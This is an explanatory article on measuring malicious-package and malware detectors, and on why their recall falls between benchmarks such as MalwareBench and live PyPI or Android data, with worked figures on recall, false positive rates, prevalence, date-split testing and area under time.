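# Why malware and malicious-package detectors lose recall between benchmark and live use, and how to measure it

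## What a malicious-package detector does and how its recall is measured

A malicious-package detector examines published software packages and scores or classifies each one as malicious or benign. Detectors rely on known malware, either as training data or as the basis for rules that people write. Researchers usually test a detector on a benchmark, a fixed collection of labelled packages, and many detectors catch nearly all the malware there. The same detectors often catch a much smaller share of the malware among newly published packages.

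### Registries, releases and install scripts

A registry is a public service where anyone can publish software packages, such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. npm has more than 3.57 million packages (Guo, Liu and colleagues, *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?*, 2026), and PyPI gained more than 130,000 new projects in a single year (PyPI, 2025). npm does not require packages to be scanned before publication. PyPI relies heavily on outside researchers who scan new uploads and report what they find (PyPI, *Incident Report*, 2026).

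PyPI's *Project Quarantine* (2024) explains that a PyPI project has releases and each release has files. A release is one published version of a package, and most evaluations on live data count releases. A malicious project usually has a single release with one or two files, while a healthy project may publish a new release every week.

An install script is code that the package manager runs automatically when someone installs a package. On npm, a package can declare commands to run before, during or after installation. On PyPI, setup.py serves much the same purpose when the installer builds a package from source. Honest packages use install scripts mostly to compile components written in C or C++, and *npms defaults are bad* (2026) describes the number of packages that need them as "vanishingly small". Attackers like them because the code runs even if the victim never uses the package after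 installing it. Guo and colleagues cite an earlier count in which 2.2% of npm packages declared install scripts, compared with 81.6% of package versions in their own collection of npm malware.

That difference makes an install script a very strong clue that a package is malicious, though the clue may not last. GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) announced version 12 of npm in July. This version no longer runs the install scripts of a project's dependencies unless the user allows them, so attackers now have less reason to put their code there.

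### One package from publication to removal

On January 29, 2025, at 15:52 UTC, a PyPI user with no earlier activity published a package named deepseeek, a misspelling of the AI company DeepSeek. A twin package, deepseekai, followed twenty minutes later. When a user typed the package's name as a command, its code sent information about the user and the computer to a server the attacker controlled, along with environment variables, which often hold passwords and access keys. Positive Technologies' *Malicious packages deepseeek and deepseekai published in Python Package Index* gives the full sequence of events.

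Positive Technologies, a security company that scans new PyPI packages, found and reported the two packages. PyPI quarantined both at 16:21, less than half an hour after the first upload. Quarantine prevents anyone from installing a project but lets an administrator restore it if the report was wrong. Twenty minutes after the quarantine, the administrators permanently deleted deepseeek. By then the two packages had 222 downloads in total. That figure overstates the number of victims because mirrors and researchers also download new packages, as PyPI's *Malware Distribution and Domain Abuse* (2024) points out about a similar case.

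The package ditenv, whose name resembles that of the popular dotenv, ran its malicious code during installation. According to OSV's *MAL-2026-6381* (2026), an entry in a public database of security advisories, its setup.py replaced the normal install command with code that sent out every environment variable. Removal can also take longer. PyPI dealt with 66% of the malware reports it handled in 2025 within four hours and 92% within a day, but those figures exclude packages that nobody reported.

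Most malware on PyPI arrives like this, as a new package under a new name. Less often, attackers add it to a package that people already trust. Attackers obtained a publishing credential for litellm, a widely used Python library, and put out releases that stole passwords and keys. Users downloaded them more than 119,000 times in about two and a half hours. An ordinary recall figure gives such a release the same weight as deepseeek, because each counts as one item, caught or missed.

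### Kinds of detector

All detectors face the difficulty that malicious and benign packages call the same functions, which Guo and colleagues describe as the gap between capability and intent. A build script and an attacker's remote shell can both use the JavaScript function that starts another program, so a detector has to find further evidence of purpose.

In the oldest approach, an analyst studies known malware and writes rules by hand to match it. GuardDog, an open-source tool from the monitoring company Datadog, checks code and metadata against such rules and traces data from sensitive sources to the network. Two of its 22 rules for npm, one for abuse of install scripts and one for suspicious web links, produce over 90% of its detections. What a rule misses depends on how strict it is. One rule in GENIE, another tool of this kind, matches only code that sends at least three different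 pieces of system information to the same destination, so it misses a package that steals two.

A trained classifier works from features, which are numbers that summarise a package's code. *One Detector Fits All* (Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues, 2025) uses several hundred, including whether setup.py contains an install hook, how often the code calls each of 215 security-relevant functions, and how random its text strings look, since encoded text looks more random than ordinary text. A learning algorithm, in this case one that combines many decision trees, finds combinations of features that separate malicious from benign packages in the training data. The resulting model then gives each new package a score. *MalGuard* (2025) reports that training such a model takes about five seconds and checking a package takes under a second.

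Some tools run the package and monitor its behavior. HERCULE, which *LLM-Enhanced Hierarchical Heterogeneous Graph Representation Learning for Malicious Python Package Detection* (2026) uses as a comparison, installs packages in isolated containers and monitors their requests to the operating system. This can reveal disguised code, but only if the code acts during the test. Installation alone would not have triggered deepseeek's code, which ran only after the user typed a command.

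Language models can read the code instead. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Detect npm Malicious Packages* (Zahan, Burckhardt and colleagues, 2024) describes SocketAI, in which a model drafts reports on each file, criticises them, and writes a final report with a malware score between 0 and 1. With GPT-4, it reached 99% precision on their benchmark. Guo and colleagues rebuilt the procedure from the published prompts and ran it on the smaller GPT-4.1 mini. It caught only 44% of their malware and took 146 seconds per package, compared with 2.55 for GuardDog. IntelGuard, which uses the same small model but first retrieves similar known malware for comparison, caught 94%. So you can predict rather little about a detector's recall from its type.

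### From counts to measures

Four counts summarise any detector's results on a labelled set of packages. The counts below are from Montaruli and colleagues, who ran a trained classifier on releases uploaded to PyPI between October and December 2024.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 246 | 108 | 354 |
| Benign | 1,210 | 120,832 | 122,042 |
| Total | 1,456 | 120,940 | 122,396 |

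Recall, also called the true positive rate, is the share of malicious items that the detector flags, here 246 of 354, or 69.5%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign items that it wrongly flags, 1,210 of 122,042, or 0.99%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are malicious, 246 of 1,456, or 16.9%. Prevalence is a property of the feed rather than the detector. It is the share of all items that are malicious, 354 of 122,396, or 0.29%. The labels came from public databases of malicious packages and from the researchers' own checks of what their detectors flagged, so any malware that nobody found is counted as benign.

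Papers often also report accuracy, the share of all items that the detector classifies correctly. Here it is 98.9%. A program that never flagged anything would score 99.7%, so accuracy is not a useful measure when malware is rare. Another common measure, F1, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it has the same problems as precision, which are described below.

The table also depends on where someone sets the classifier's threshold, the score above which it raises an alert. Lowering the threshold catches more malware but also flags more benign packages. Recall therefore means little without the false positive rate (FPR), because a program that flags everything has perfect recall. Packj, a tool that looks for sensitive function calls, comes close to flagging everything in its static mode. On the benchmark of Guo and colleagues, it caught 98.7% of the malware, the best recall of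 any tool they tested, but it also flagged 6,234 of the 7,288 benign packages, an FPR of 86%. GuardDog is the more useful tool, because it caught 89.9% of the malware with an FPR that works out at about 2.5%.

The usual remedy is to compare recall at a fixed FPR. To measure recall at 1% FPR, the tester sets the threshold so that 1% of the benign packages score above it, then calculates the share of malicious packages that do. Montaruli and colleagues measured GuardDog's recall at 1% FPR on Python packages as 6.6%, compared with the 89.9% from Guo and colleagues. The two studies used different packages and programming languages, so the stricter limit on false alarms may not explain the whole gap. Quoting either number without its test conditions would be misleading.

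The acceptable FPR depends on who reads the alerts. At 1%, the PyPI test produced about 15 false alarms a day. With the threshold set for an FPR of 0.1%, a later version of the same detector found 2.48 malicious packages a day on PyPI and raised 2.18 false alarms. PyPI began its own malware-scanning pilot in 2020 and dropped it two years later because it raised too many false alarms. A company that watches only the packages it uses can tolerate a much higher FPR. With the threshold set for 10%, monitoring 1,596 packages produced 1.24 false alarms a day.

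### Why precision moves when recall does not

Precision follows from the other measures. Take a feed in which a share p of the items is malicious, and a detector with recall r and false positive rate f. Out of all items, the detector correctly flags a share r × p and wrongly flags a share f × (1 − p). Precision is the correct part of the total:

precision = (r × p) / (r × p + f × (1 − p))

Using the table's figures, correct alerts make up 0.201% of all releases and false alerts make up 0.989%, so 16.9% of alerts are again correct.

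If the detector's recall stays at 69.5% and its FPR at 0.99%, its precision still falls as prevalence falls, because there are more benign packages for it to flag by mistake for each malicious one. The Python part of MalwareBench, a common benchmark in this field, has 3,190 malicious and 3,368 benign packages, a prevalence of 49%. At that prevalence, precision would be 98.5%. It would be 41% at a prevalence of 1%, and under 7% at one in a thousand.

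Adding a million benign packages to the test doesn't change recall, because recall uses only the malicious row, where the 246 and the 354 stay the same. A drop in recall is therefore much better evidence of a problem with the detector than a drop in precision is. Montaruli and colleagues compare their own loss of recall with an earlier study in which precision fell from roughly 95% to 18.5% on real-world data, and describe that as an even larger drop in performance. The comparison is unsound because a detector with 95% precision on a balanced benchmark could lose that much precision, or more, solely because malicious packages are less prevalent in real-world data.

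Recall at a fixed FPR depends on the benign packages' scores, which set the threshold, but not on how many benign packages there are. If the detector scores the benign packages on a live feed as more suspicious than those in the benchmark, the tester has to raise the threshold to keep the FPR at 1%, and recall falls even if the malware is the same.

### Held-out testing and its assumption

A trained classifier usually does well on the packages it learned from, so testers train it on part of the dataset and measure recall on the rest, called the held-out split. Cross-validation makes better use of a small dataset by repeating this with different splits. In five-fold cross-validation, the tester divides the data into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, repeats until each part has been the test set once, and averages the five results.

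The full dataset in *MalwareBench* (Montaruli et al., 2024) contains 20,792 packages from npm and PyPI, 6,659 of them malicious. It combines existing malware collections and internal data from the security company Socket with popular and newly released packages.

Held-out testing measures how well a detector does on packages it has not seen, provided that they come from the same source as the training data. A random split ensures this by dividing one collection of old packages into training and test sets. Applying the result to next month's uploads also assumes that future packages will resemble past ones. A date split, in which every training item is older than every test item, can test this assumption, but a random split cannot. The assumption is hard to rely on for malware because its authors try to evade detection. When Montaruli and colleagues rewrote the malicious packages in their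 held-out data to disguise the code without changing what it did, recall at a 1% false positive rate (FPR) fell from 95% to 24%.

At a 1% false positive rate, a detector caught about 95% of the malicious packages held out from MalwareBench, a dataset collected in autumn 2023. At the same false positive rate, it caught only about 69% of the known malicious releases that reached PyPI a year later. The malware on the live feed was not aimed at this particular detector, and the loss of recall was smaller than for malware that was.

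## A detector measured on a benchmark and then on the live PyPI feed

The fall from about 95% to 69% comes from a single study, which Montaruli and colleagues presented at the security conference ACSAC in December 2025. They trained a detector on MalwareBench and ran it on nearly everything uploaded to PyPI during two later periods. They published the counts of hits, misses and false alarms behind most of their results, so readers can check how large the loss is and what might explain it.

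### Training data and live data

Montaruli and colleagues trained and tested their detectors on the Python part of MalwareBench, which has 3,190 malicious and 3,368 benign packages. They compared three learning methods based on decision trees, using five-fold cross-validation. At 1% FPR, a single tree caught 69.1% of the held-out malware. A random forest, which combines many independently grown trees, caught 90.5%. XGBoost, which adds trees one at a time to correct earlier trees' errors, caught 95.3%. The researchers used only XGBoost from then on, so it is unknown whether the other two methods would have lost more or less recall than XGBoost on live data.

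Each of the five test parts has about 674 benign packages, so a 1% FPR allows only six false positives in each, and a few unusual packages can shift the threshold.

For the live data, Montaruli and colleagues followed PyPI's public feeds of new packages and releases. They collected 122,398 releases of 48,712 packages between October 2 and December 21, 2024, and 91,949 releases of 38,567 packages between March 31 and May 6, 2025. They left out packages without source code. The published counts cover slightly fewer releases, 122,396 for the autumn and 91,824 for the spring.

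After each period, the researchers looked up the packages in two databases of known malware, a public one run by the Open Source Security Foundation and a private one run by PyPI. They also checked by hand everything that their detectors had flagged. In *SourceBroken*, a separate paper on the autumn data, Montaruli, Ponta and colleagues (2025) report that they took the labels five days after collection ended and found them still valid five months later. Of the 210 malicious packages they analysed there, 33 appeared only in PyPI's private database, so an outsider with access to only the public one would have counted them as benign. All the live recall figures give the share of known malware that the detectors flagged.

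Results on MalwareBench are per package, while the live results are per release. The autumn's 354 malicious releases came from about 214 packages, so a package with several malicious releases counts more toward live recall than one with a single malicious release. Recall per package could be higher or lower than recall per release, and the published counts don't show which.

### The loss of recall

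The table gives recall at a nominal 1% FPR for XGBoost.

| Training data | MalwareBench | Autumn 2024 | Spring 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalwareBench | 95.3% | 68.4% | 68.1% |
| MalwareBench plus disguised copies | 95.6% | 69.5% | 70.8% |
| MalwareBench and autumn releases | – | – | 77.3% |
| MalwareBench and autumn releases, plus disguised copies | – | – | 83.3% |

The disguised copies come from adversarial training, in which the researchers rewrite some of the training malware to look different but do the same thing, then add the rewritten packages to the training data.

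The model without disguised copies caught 242 of the 354 malicious releases in the autumn, a loss of 27 percentage points from the benchmark. Chance can't account for that. If the releases were independent, the margin of error on the autumn figure would be about five points either way. Attackers often publish the same code under several names, so the real margin is wider, but hardly wide enough to explain the loss.

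The model with disguised copies caught 246, only four more. Even this small lead may be overstated, because Montaruli and colleagues tried ten amounts of disguised copies and chose the one that did best on the autumn releases, the same test that produced the 69.5%. The other nine amounts all gave a lower recall than using no copies at all. The 68.4% from the model without copies involved no such choice, so it is the safer figure to quote for the loss.

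Both models also missed mostly the same malware. Together they caught 254 releases. One model missed 112 and the other missed 108, and 100 of those releases got past both. Training on a different random draw of packages would therefore probably not have caught many of these 100. The misses are likely due to the features and training data, since the two models used the same features and most of the same training data.

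### A small lead on the benchmark and a large one on PyPI

The researchers built their detector by adding features to an open-source tool that Piergiorgio Ladisa and colleagues had released in 2023. SAP, the software company where much of this work took place, describes the tool's original features as simple ones, based on the text of the code and the size and makeup of the package. These features transfer easily between programming languages because they don't depend on what the code does.

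Some of the added features count calls to security-relevant functions, and others count signs of disguised code. Five more detect suspicious sequences, such as a call that reads information about the computer followed later in the same file by a call that uses the network. Either call is ordinary on its own, but a program that steals information usually needs both, in that order.

Montaruli and colleagues trained the same kind of model with and without the additions. These are the results without disguised copies, again at 1% FPR:

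| Features | Recall on MalwareBench | Recall, autumn 2024 | Malicious releases missed, autumn 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 93.0% | 44.1% | 198 of 354 |
| Older and added | 95.3% | 68.4% | 112 of 354 |

The detectors differed by only 2.3 points on the benchmark, so someone choosing between them there might reasonably prefer the older features, which are simpler and also work for npm. On PyPI the difference was 24.3 points, and that choice would have let through 86 more malicious releases in under three months. Both detectors ran on the same releases and raised almost the same number of false alarms (1,218 and 1,210), so neither prevalence nor a looser threshold can explain the difference.

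MalwareBench could not show this because both feature sets already scored near the maximum on it. If its malicious and benign packages differ in many ways, a model can separate them by size or wording, with little need for information about what the code does. Malicious and benign packages in the live feed seem to differ less in these ways. This explanation fits the results, but the researchers did not test it directly. They also added all the new features together, so it isn't known which ones improved detection.

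They also used MalwareBench to design the additions, choosing the list of functions partly by studying its malware and testing the suspicious sequences on it. This could have inflated the new features' benefit on the benchmark, but that benefit was small. The large benefit came on releases from a year later, where using MalwareBench in the design could not have helped in the same way.

### How much of the fall in precision is due to prevalence

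Precision fell much further than recall. On MalwareBench, 95% recall at a 1% FPR means about 3,030 correct alerts and 34 false ones, a precision of 98.9%. On the autumn releases, the model with disguised copies had a precision of 16.9%.

To find out how much of this is the detector's fault, suppose that the detector had lost nothing and still caught 95% of the malware at 1% FPR. With the autumn prevalence of 0.29%, the formula for precision gives:

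correct alerts = 0.95 × 0.0029 = 0.00275 of all releases

false alerts = 0.01 × 0.9971 = 0.00997 of all releases

precision = 0.00275 / (0.00275 + 0.00997) = about 22%

So the change in prevalence alone would have cut precision from 98.9% to about 22%. The loss of recall cut it further, to 17%. Of the 82 points of lost precision, 77 are due to prevalence and about five to the detector. If the loss of recall is applied first, the detector's share is 0.4 points, because at MalwareBench's prevalence a recall of 69.5% still gives a precision of 98.5%.

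A detector that caught all 354 malicious releases and flagged 1% of the benign ones would have a precision of 22.5%, which is not much better. Raising precision on PyPI requires lowering the FPR, because better recall would hardly help.

The loss of recall matters because it let more malicious releases through. The detector missed 108, six times the roughly 18 it would have missed at 95% recall, and its precision barely reflected the increase.

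The spring results show the same effect on a smaller scale. The original model's recall was almost unchanged, at 68.1%, and it raised slightly fewer false alarms per benign release, but its precision dropped from 16.7% to 15.6% because prevalence had fallen to 0.24%.

Montaruli and colleagues also compare their final detector's 18.7% precision at 1% FPR with the 4.4% that Ladisa and colleagues obtained in a ten-day trial on PyPI and npm, and they credit the improvement to their own features and training. The two trials covered different releases, though, and a difference in prevalence or threshold could produce much of that gap. The comparison on identical releases is sounder and shows a smaller gain, from 11.4% precision with the older features to 16.7% with the extended set.

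### Retraining on live releases

The researchers then added the autumn releases to the training data and tested on the spring ones. To keep unknown malware out of the benign examples, they drew those examples only from packages with a fairly high popularity score. Recall rose from 68.1% to 77.3% for the model trained without disguised copies and from 70.8% to 83.3% for the model trained with them. The better model caught 180 of the 216 malicious releases, 27 more than before, with slightly fewer false alarms.

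The autumn set had only 354 malicious releases, about a ninth of the number already in MalwareBench. Adding them and the accompanying benign releases still recovered around half of what the better model had lost, and about a third of what the other had lost.

Montaruli and colleagues have some evidence that the malware the retrained detector caught in the spring was not simply old malware published again. They grouped the packages it caught at a stricter threshold into campaigns, meaning groups of packages with the same or nearly the same malicious code. They found 22 campaigns, and the packages in a campaign usually appeared on the same day or within a few days. The spring collection began more than three months after the autumn one ended, so few campaigns should have spanned both. However, attackers can reuse parts of their code much later, and the researchers did not compare the two sets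 for this.

The gain is also less certain than it would be with 27 unrelated releases, because a detector tends to catch or miss a whole campaign at once. A few campaigns could therefore account for most of the improvement.

Montaruli and colleagues conclude that MalwareBench does not fully represent the packages on PyPI. The retraining result supports that, but it doesn't show what is missing from MalwareBench. The autumn releases were newer than the benchmark, came from the same feed as the test data, and made the training set larger. Any of these could have raised recall.

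### What different thresholds cost

The model retrained with disguised copies became the final detector. The table shows its results on the 91,824 spring releases at five FPR limits. The last column is the average number of false alarms per day over the 37 days.

| Highest FPR allowed | Malicious releases caught (of 216) | Recall | Precision | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 208 | 96.3% | 0.75% | 743 |
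| 10% | 196 | 90.7% | 2.1% | 247 |
| 1% | 180 | 83.3% | 18.7% | 21 |
| 0.1% | 92 | 42.6% | 53.2% | 2.2 |
| 0.05% | 77 | 35.6% | 68.8% | 0.9 |

Going from 1% to 0.1% removes 700 false alarms over the whole period but loses 88 malicious releases, nearly half of those the detector had caught. The results above 1% show that the detector still ranks most malware as fairly suspicious. Of the 36 malicious releases it missed at 1%, it caught 16 at 10% and all but eight at 30%. It missed most of the 36 because it ranked thousands of benign releases as at least as suspicious.

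The benchmark has no figure comparable to the 42.6%. Each test part has only 674 benign packages, so a single false alarm gives an FPR of 0.15%, and an FPR of 0.1% can only mean no false alarms. Most of the difference between the 42.6% and the benchmark's 95% comes from the stricter threshold, so it would be wrong to call that difference a loss on live data.

Montaruli and colleagues recommend the 0.1% setting for PyPI's own staff. They rely on interviews by Duc-Ly Vu and colleagues, in which PyPI's maintainers said they could spare about 20 minutes a week to review alerts. Montaruli and colleagues allow about a minute per alert, so the detector's false alarms would take about 15 minutes a week. But this leaves out the correct alerts, which someone also has to read to find out that they are correct. The detector raised about 33 alerts a week in total, which would take about 33 minutes. The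 0.05% setting, with about 21 alerts a week, nearly fits the time available, but at that setting the detector catches little more than a third of the known malware.

### How the researchers set the thresholds

Montaruli and colleagues do not say explicitly which benign packages they used to set the thresholds for the live results, but they appear to have used the live releases themselves. They ran eleven versions of the model on the autumn releases, and each raised between 1,210 and 1,220 false alarms, although recall ranged from 41% to 69%. One percent of the benign autumn releases is 1,220. Thresholds carried over from MalwareBench would almost certainly have produced more varied false alarm counts.

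In the spring results, the false alarms again come within ten of the limit at the 10% and 30% settings. At 1%, the four models raised between 781 and 798 false alarms, but the limit allowed 916, so their actual FPR was about 0.86%. Their recall at exactly 1% might have been slightly higher. The four models can still be compared with each other because they all raised nearly the same number of false alarms.

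Setting thresholds on the test data is a reasonable way to compare detectors because it gives them all the same false positive rate (FPR). In live use, an operator has to choose the threshold before the releases arrive, so the actual FPR may differ from the planned one.

For a large software company, the researchers also ran the final detector on 1,596 releases of 584 packages that the company used in its products. They chose the threshold that gave an FPR of 10% on the spring feed, and it flagged 46 of the company's releases, or 2.9%. The threshold that gave an FPR of 1% on the feed flagged two, or 0.13%. The detector evidently scores established packages as less suspicious than new uploads in general. None of the company's packages was attacked during the test, so recall could not be measured on them. The 90.7% recall at the chosen threshold comes from malware on PyPI as a whole, and is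 weak evidence that the detector would catch a tampered release of a trusted library.

The drop in recall from 95% to 68% at 1% FPR could mean that the malware received lower scores on the live feed, that benign packages received higher ones, or both. Telling these apart would require fixing the threshold on MalwareBench and reporting both recall and FPR on the live releases, which the published results don't do. If recall stayed near 95% while the FPR rose to several percent, the detector would still recognise the malware, and its weakness would be false alarms.

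### Age and collection changed together

The live releases are one year and about a year and a half newer than *MalwareBench*, so the detector may have aged. But the live data were also collected differently. *MalwareBench* combines packages from several sources, whereas the live sets include whatever people uploaded. Both the age of the data and the collection method changed between the benchmark and the autumn test, so the study cannot separate their effects.

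Without retraining, the original model had a recall of 68.4% in the autumn test and 68.1% in the spring test about five months later. If the detector lost recall steadily with age, we would expect a larger drop, so this is weak evidence that the main cause was how the samples were collected. With 354 and 216 malicious releases in the two tests, the difference in recall has a margin of error of about eight points, so the tests could have missed a real decline of several points. Most of the ageing could also have happened in the first year.

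*SourceBroken* contains a clearer case of a collapse in performance that had little to do with attackers. Montaruli and colleagues tested SourceRank, a score that Libraries.io computes from 18 measures of a package's popularity and quality, on MalwareBench and on the autumn packages. Using the cut-off that worked best on MalwareBench, the score's F1 for separating malicious from benign packages fell from 94.5% there to 3.7% on the autumn packages. Libraries.io deducts five points from a package that its registry has removed, and it had done so for the malware in MalwareBench. The score had therefore worked on the benchmark largely because somebody had already caught the malware. Libraries.io had made the deduction for only six of the 210 malicious packages from the autumn, even five months later. When the researchers made the missing deductions themselves, F1 rose to 80%.

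The detector did not use SourceRank, so this fault can't explain its loss of recall. The fault does show that how people assemble a benchmark can create most of a gap like this one without any change in the malware. Repeated code is another possible source of the gap. When the SAP team behind the older features removed duplicates from a well-known malware collection, the number of Python samples fell from 273 to 92. If MalwareBench also has many near copies, a random split will put some of them in both the training and test data, which will make recall on the benchmark too high.

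To measure the effect of age alone, a tester would need packages collected the same way before and after some date, and would train the detector on the older ones and test it on the newer ones.

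## Splitting the data by date to measure the effect of age

Most of what researchers know about testing detectors by date comes from work on Android malware. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) sets out three constraints that a date split must meet and presents software that enforces them. The method needs little change for malicious packages.

### Procedure and constraints

The tester dates every item in the collection, picks a cut-off date, trains the detector only on the older items and tests it on the newer ones. The tester divides the newer items into periods, such as months or quarters, and measures recall and the false positive rate (FPR) in each, because a single figure for the whole test set would not show when recall fell. Each period needs enough malware to give a meaningful recall figure. At the rate Montaruli and colleagues found on PyPI in autumn 2024, a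 month has about 130 known malicious releases, many of them from the same campaigns.

The most important constraint is that the training data contain nothing newer than the test data. Malware comes in families that share code, and cross-validation nearly always puts some members of each family in the training data. The detector then only has to recognise variants of malware it has already seen. In live use, it also encounters families that appeared after it was trained.

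Malicious and benign test items must also come from the same period. If the benign apps in a test date from 2016 and the malicious ones from 2014, the detector can score well just by telling new apps from old ones, since some of the Android functions the newer apps call did not exist in 2014. A mismatch in the training data alone doesn't inflate the result, but it can teach the detector the same irrelevant difference.

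Finally, the prevalence of malware in the test data must be close to the real one, because precision and F1 depend on it. Pendlebury and colleagues used 10% for Android, after finding estimates between 6% and 18.8%. Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024), in an extended version of *TESSERACT*, warn against treating 10% as a universal figure, and for PyPI it would be more than thirty times too high. A tester who reports only recall and FPR, which don't depend on prevalence, can use equal numbers of malicious and benign items.

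### What the constraints revealed about Android detectors

Pendlebury and colleagues tested two detectors, Drebin and MaMaDroid, on 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, a tenth of them malicious. The apps came from AndroZoo, a public archive of apps from several app stores. The table gives F1, on a scale from 0 to 1, for different ways of splitting this dataset.

| Split | Drebin | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
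| Ten-fold cross-validation | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Training apps newer than test apps | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Malicious and benign apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Training on 2014, testing on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

Only the last row meets all three constraints, and both detectors score lowest there. MaMaDroid's cross-validation score is more than twice its score in that row.

An unrealistically high share of malware in the data can hide almost all of the loss. When 90% of the training and test apps were malicious, MaMaDroid's F1 was 0.97 in cross-validation and 0.96 with the date split. That share is close to the one used for its best published result. Flagging every app as malicious would have given an F1 of 0.95.

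*Impact of "TESSERACT"* (McFadden, Kan and colleagues, 2024) reports that 415 works had cited *TESSERACT* by September 2024. It counts 61 papers that removed timing errors from their tests, 27 of which also used a realistic prevalence. According to the review *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026), any study that makes claims about future performance should now split its data by date.

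### A test by year on PyPI packages

*MalGuard* splits PyPI packages by date. The researchers had 9,664 malicious packages: 227 from 2021, 1,054 from 2022, 6,412 from 2023 and 1,971 from 2024. They added an equal number of popular benign packages from each year, trained detectors on the 2021 and 2022 packages, and tested them on each later year. One detector used XGBoost, the same learning method as Montaruli and colleagues' detector. Another, EA4MP, is a language model fine-tuned on sequences of actions in package code.

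| Test packages | XGBoost recall | XGBoost FPR | EA4MP recall | EA4MP FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–2022 | 80.3% | 11% | 90.7% | 5% |
| 2023 | 59.0% | 9% | 84.3% | 19% |
| 2024 | 53.4% | 12% | 70.5% | 26% |

The FPRs are not in the paper, but they can be calculated from its precision figures because each test had equal numbers of benign and malicious packages.

Without a date split, XGBoost's recall on the full dataset was 98.4%. The fall from 98.4% to 80.3% can't be due to age, because both figures come from tests in which the training and test packages were from the same years. Age can therefore explain at most part of the total fall from 98.4% to 53.4%.

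The training data and the features both changed. The later model trained on at most 1,281 malicious packages, compared with several thousand in the full dataset, and the researchers rebuilt its features from those older packages alone. For the full dataset, they had chosen 132 features after studying all 9,664 malicious packages, including the ones they then used for testing, which probably made the 98.4% too high. The later model's FPR was also worse, at 11% instead of about 2%.

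The losses in 2023 and 2024 are better evidence of ageing, because the model and its features stayed the same while recall fell by 21.3 points in 2023 and another 5.6 in 2024. The detector missed more of the newer malware, but its FPR hardly changed.

Some of the 21.3 points may still have other causes. Near copies of the same malware in the training and test data could have raised the 80.3%. The researchers also merged two malware collections, and there were six times as many malicious packages in 2023 as in 2022, so both the collectors and the attackers may have changed their methods.

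EA4MP seems to have aged more slowly, but its FPR rose from 5% to 26%, so it kept some of its recall by flagging more packages overall. With a threshold that held its FPR at 5%, it would have caught less than 70.5% of the malware in 2024, though the published figures don't show how much less. The figures are therefore weak evidence that language models lose recall more slowly than XGBoost.

### Summarising several periods in one number

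Pendlebury and colleagues also introduced a measure called area under time (AUT), which reduces a series of results to one number. If f(k) is a detector's result in test period k and there are N periods, then:

AUT = [(f(1) + f(2))/2 + (f(2) + f(3))/2 + … + (f(N−1) + f(N))/2] / (N − 1)

This is the area under a graph of the detector's performance over time, scaled so that a perfect detector scores 1. Performance can be recall, F1 or any other measure that ranges from 0 to 1.

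For XGBoost in *MalGuard*, the test periods are 2023 and 2024, so its AUT for recall is:

(59.0% + 53.4%) / 2 = 56.2%

EA4MP's AUT is 77.4%. The calculation should exclude the 2021–2022 results because those packages come from the training period. Including them would raise XGBoost's AUT to 62.9%, so anyone comparing AUT figures should check which periods they cover.

AUT does not account for how much malware each period contains. Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026) object to this in *EXE-Bench*, which compares 30 Windows detectors on programs collected five years after the training data. They weight each period's F1 by its number of samples. Weighting the *MalGuard* results by the number of malicious packages gives 57.7% for XGBoost and 81.1% for EA4MP. The 2023 results count more than three times as much as the 2024 results in these figures, because 2023 had more than three times as many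 malicious packages.

AUT also doesn't show the shape of the decline. A detector whose recall fell from 80% to 32.4% would have the same AUT, 56.2%, as XGBoost does here. In Pendlebury and colleagues' two-year test, a deep-learning detector had a higher AUT for F1 than Drebin (0.64 against 0.58), but Drebin did better for the first few months. An operator who retrains often might reasonably choose Drebin, so the results for each period are worth publishing alongside the AUT.

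The choice of cut-off date can also change which detector scores higher, so a single split is not enough to compare them reliably. Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Out from the TESSERACT*, trained Drebin and a deep-learning version of it, DeepDrebin, on one year of Android apps and tested them on the next. With 2016 as the training year, Drebin's AUT was 0.79 and DeepDrebin's was 0.52. With 2017 as the training year, Drebin's fell to 0.64 and DeepDrebin's rose to 0.82.

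Chow and colleagues recommend repeating the test with several cut-off dates and reporting the mean and standard deviation of AUT. On this dataset, Drebin's mean AUT was 0.70 (standard deviation 0.06) and DeepDrebin's was 0.68 (standard deviation 0.11). Researchers have begun to do this, for example in the three-year evaluation in *REPLICANT* (2026). The yearly results in *MalGuard* use a single cut-off, so the measured loss could be noticeably larger or smaller with a different one.

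### Android malware from 2013 to 2025

Two large Android datasets cover a much longer period, from 2013 to 2025 except for 2015. *LAMDA* (Haque, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) contains about a million apps, and *McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) contains 858,859. The two teams share members, and both took their apps from AndroZoo and their labels from the votes of antivirus programs, so McNdroid is not an independent check on LAMDA.

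The table gives results for LightGBM, another learning method that combines decision trees, using features from each app's code and declared permissions. The baseline row uses apps from close to the training period. For LAMDA, Haque and colleagues trained on apps from 2013 and 2014, and the baseline apps come from the last months of those two years. For McNdroid, Kamol and colleagues trained on apps from 2013 alone, and the baseline apps come from all of 2014.

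| Test apps | LAMDA recall | LAMDA FPR | LAMDA F1 | LAMDA ROC-AUC | McNdroid F1 | McNdroid ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 98.3% | 2.7% | 97.5 | 99.6 | 91.6 | 98.4 |
| 2016–2017 | 49.5% | 1.9% | 59.5 | 74.1 | 40.3 | 82.3 |
| 2018–2025 | 35.9% | 1.3% | 47.2 | 78.0 | 35.7 | 84.0 |

In LAMDA, recall fell by more than 60 points while the FPR fell slightly. As with XGBoost on PyPI, the detector got worse by missing newer malware rather than by flagging more benign apps.

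The loss in McNdroid depends heavily on the measure. Between the baseline and 2018–2025, F1 fell by 56 points but ROC-AUC fell by only 14. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. ROC-AUC is the probability, as a percentage, that the detector gives a randomly chosen malicious app a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one. Random guessing gives a ROC-AUC of 50, and a perfect ranking gives 100.

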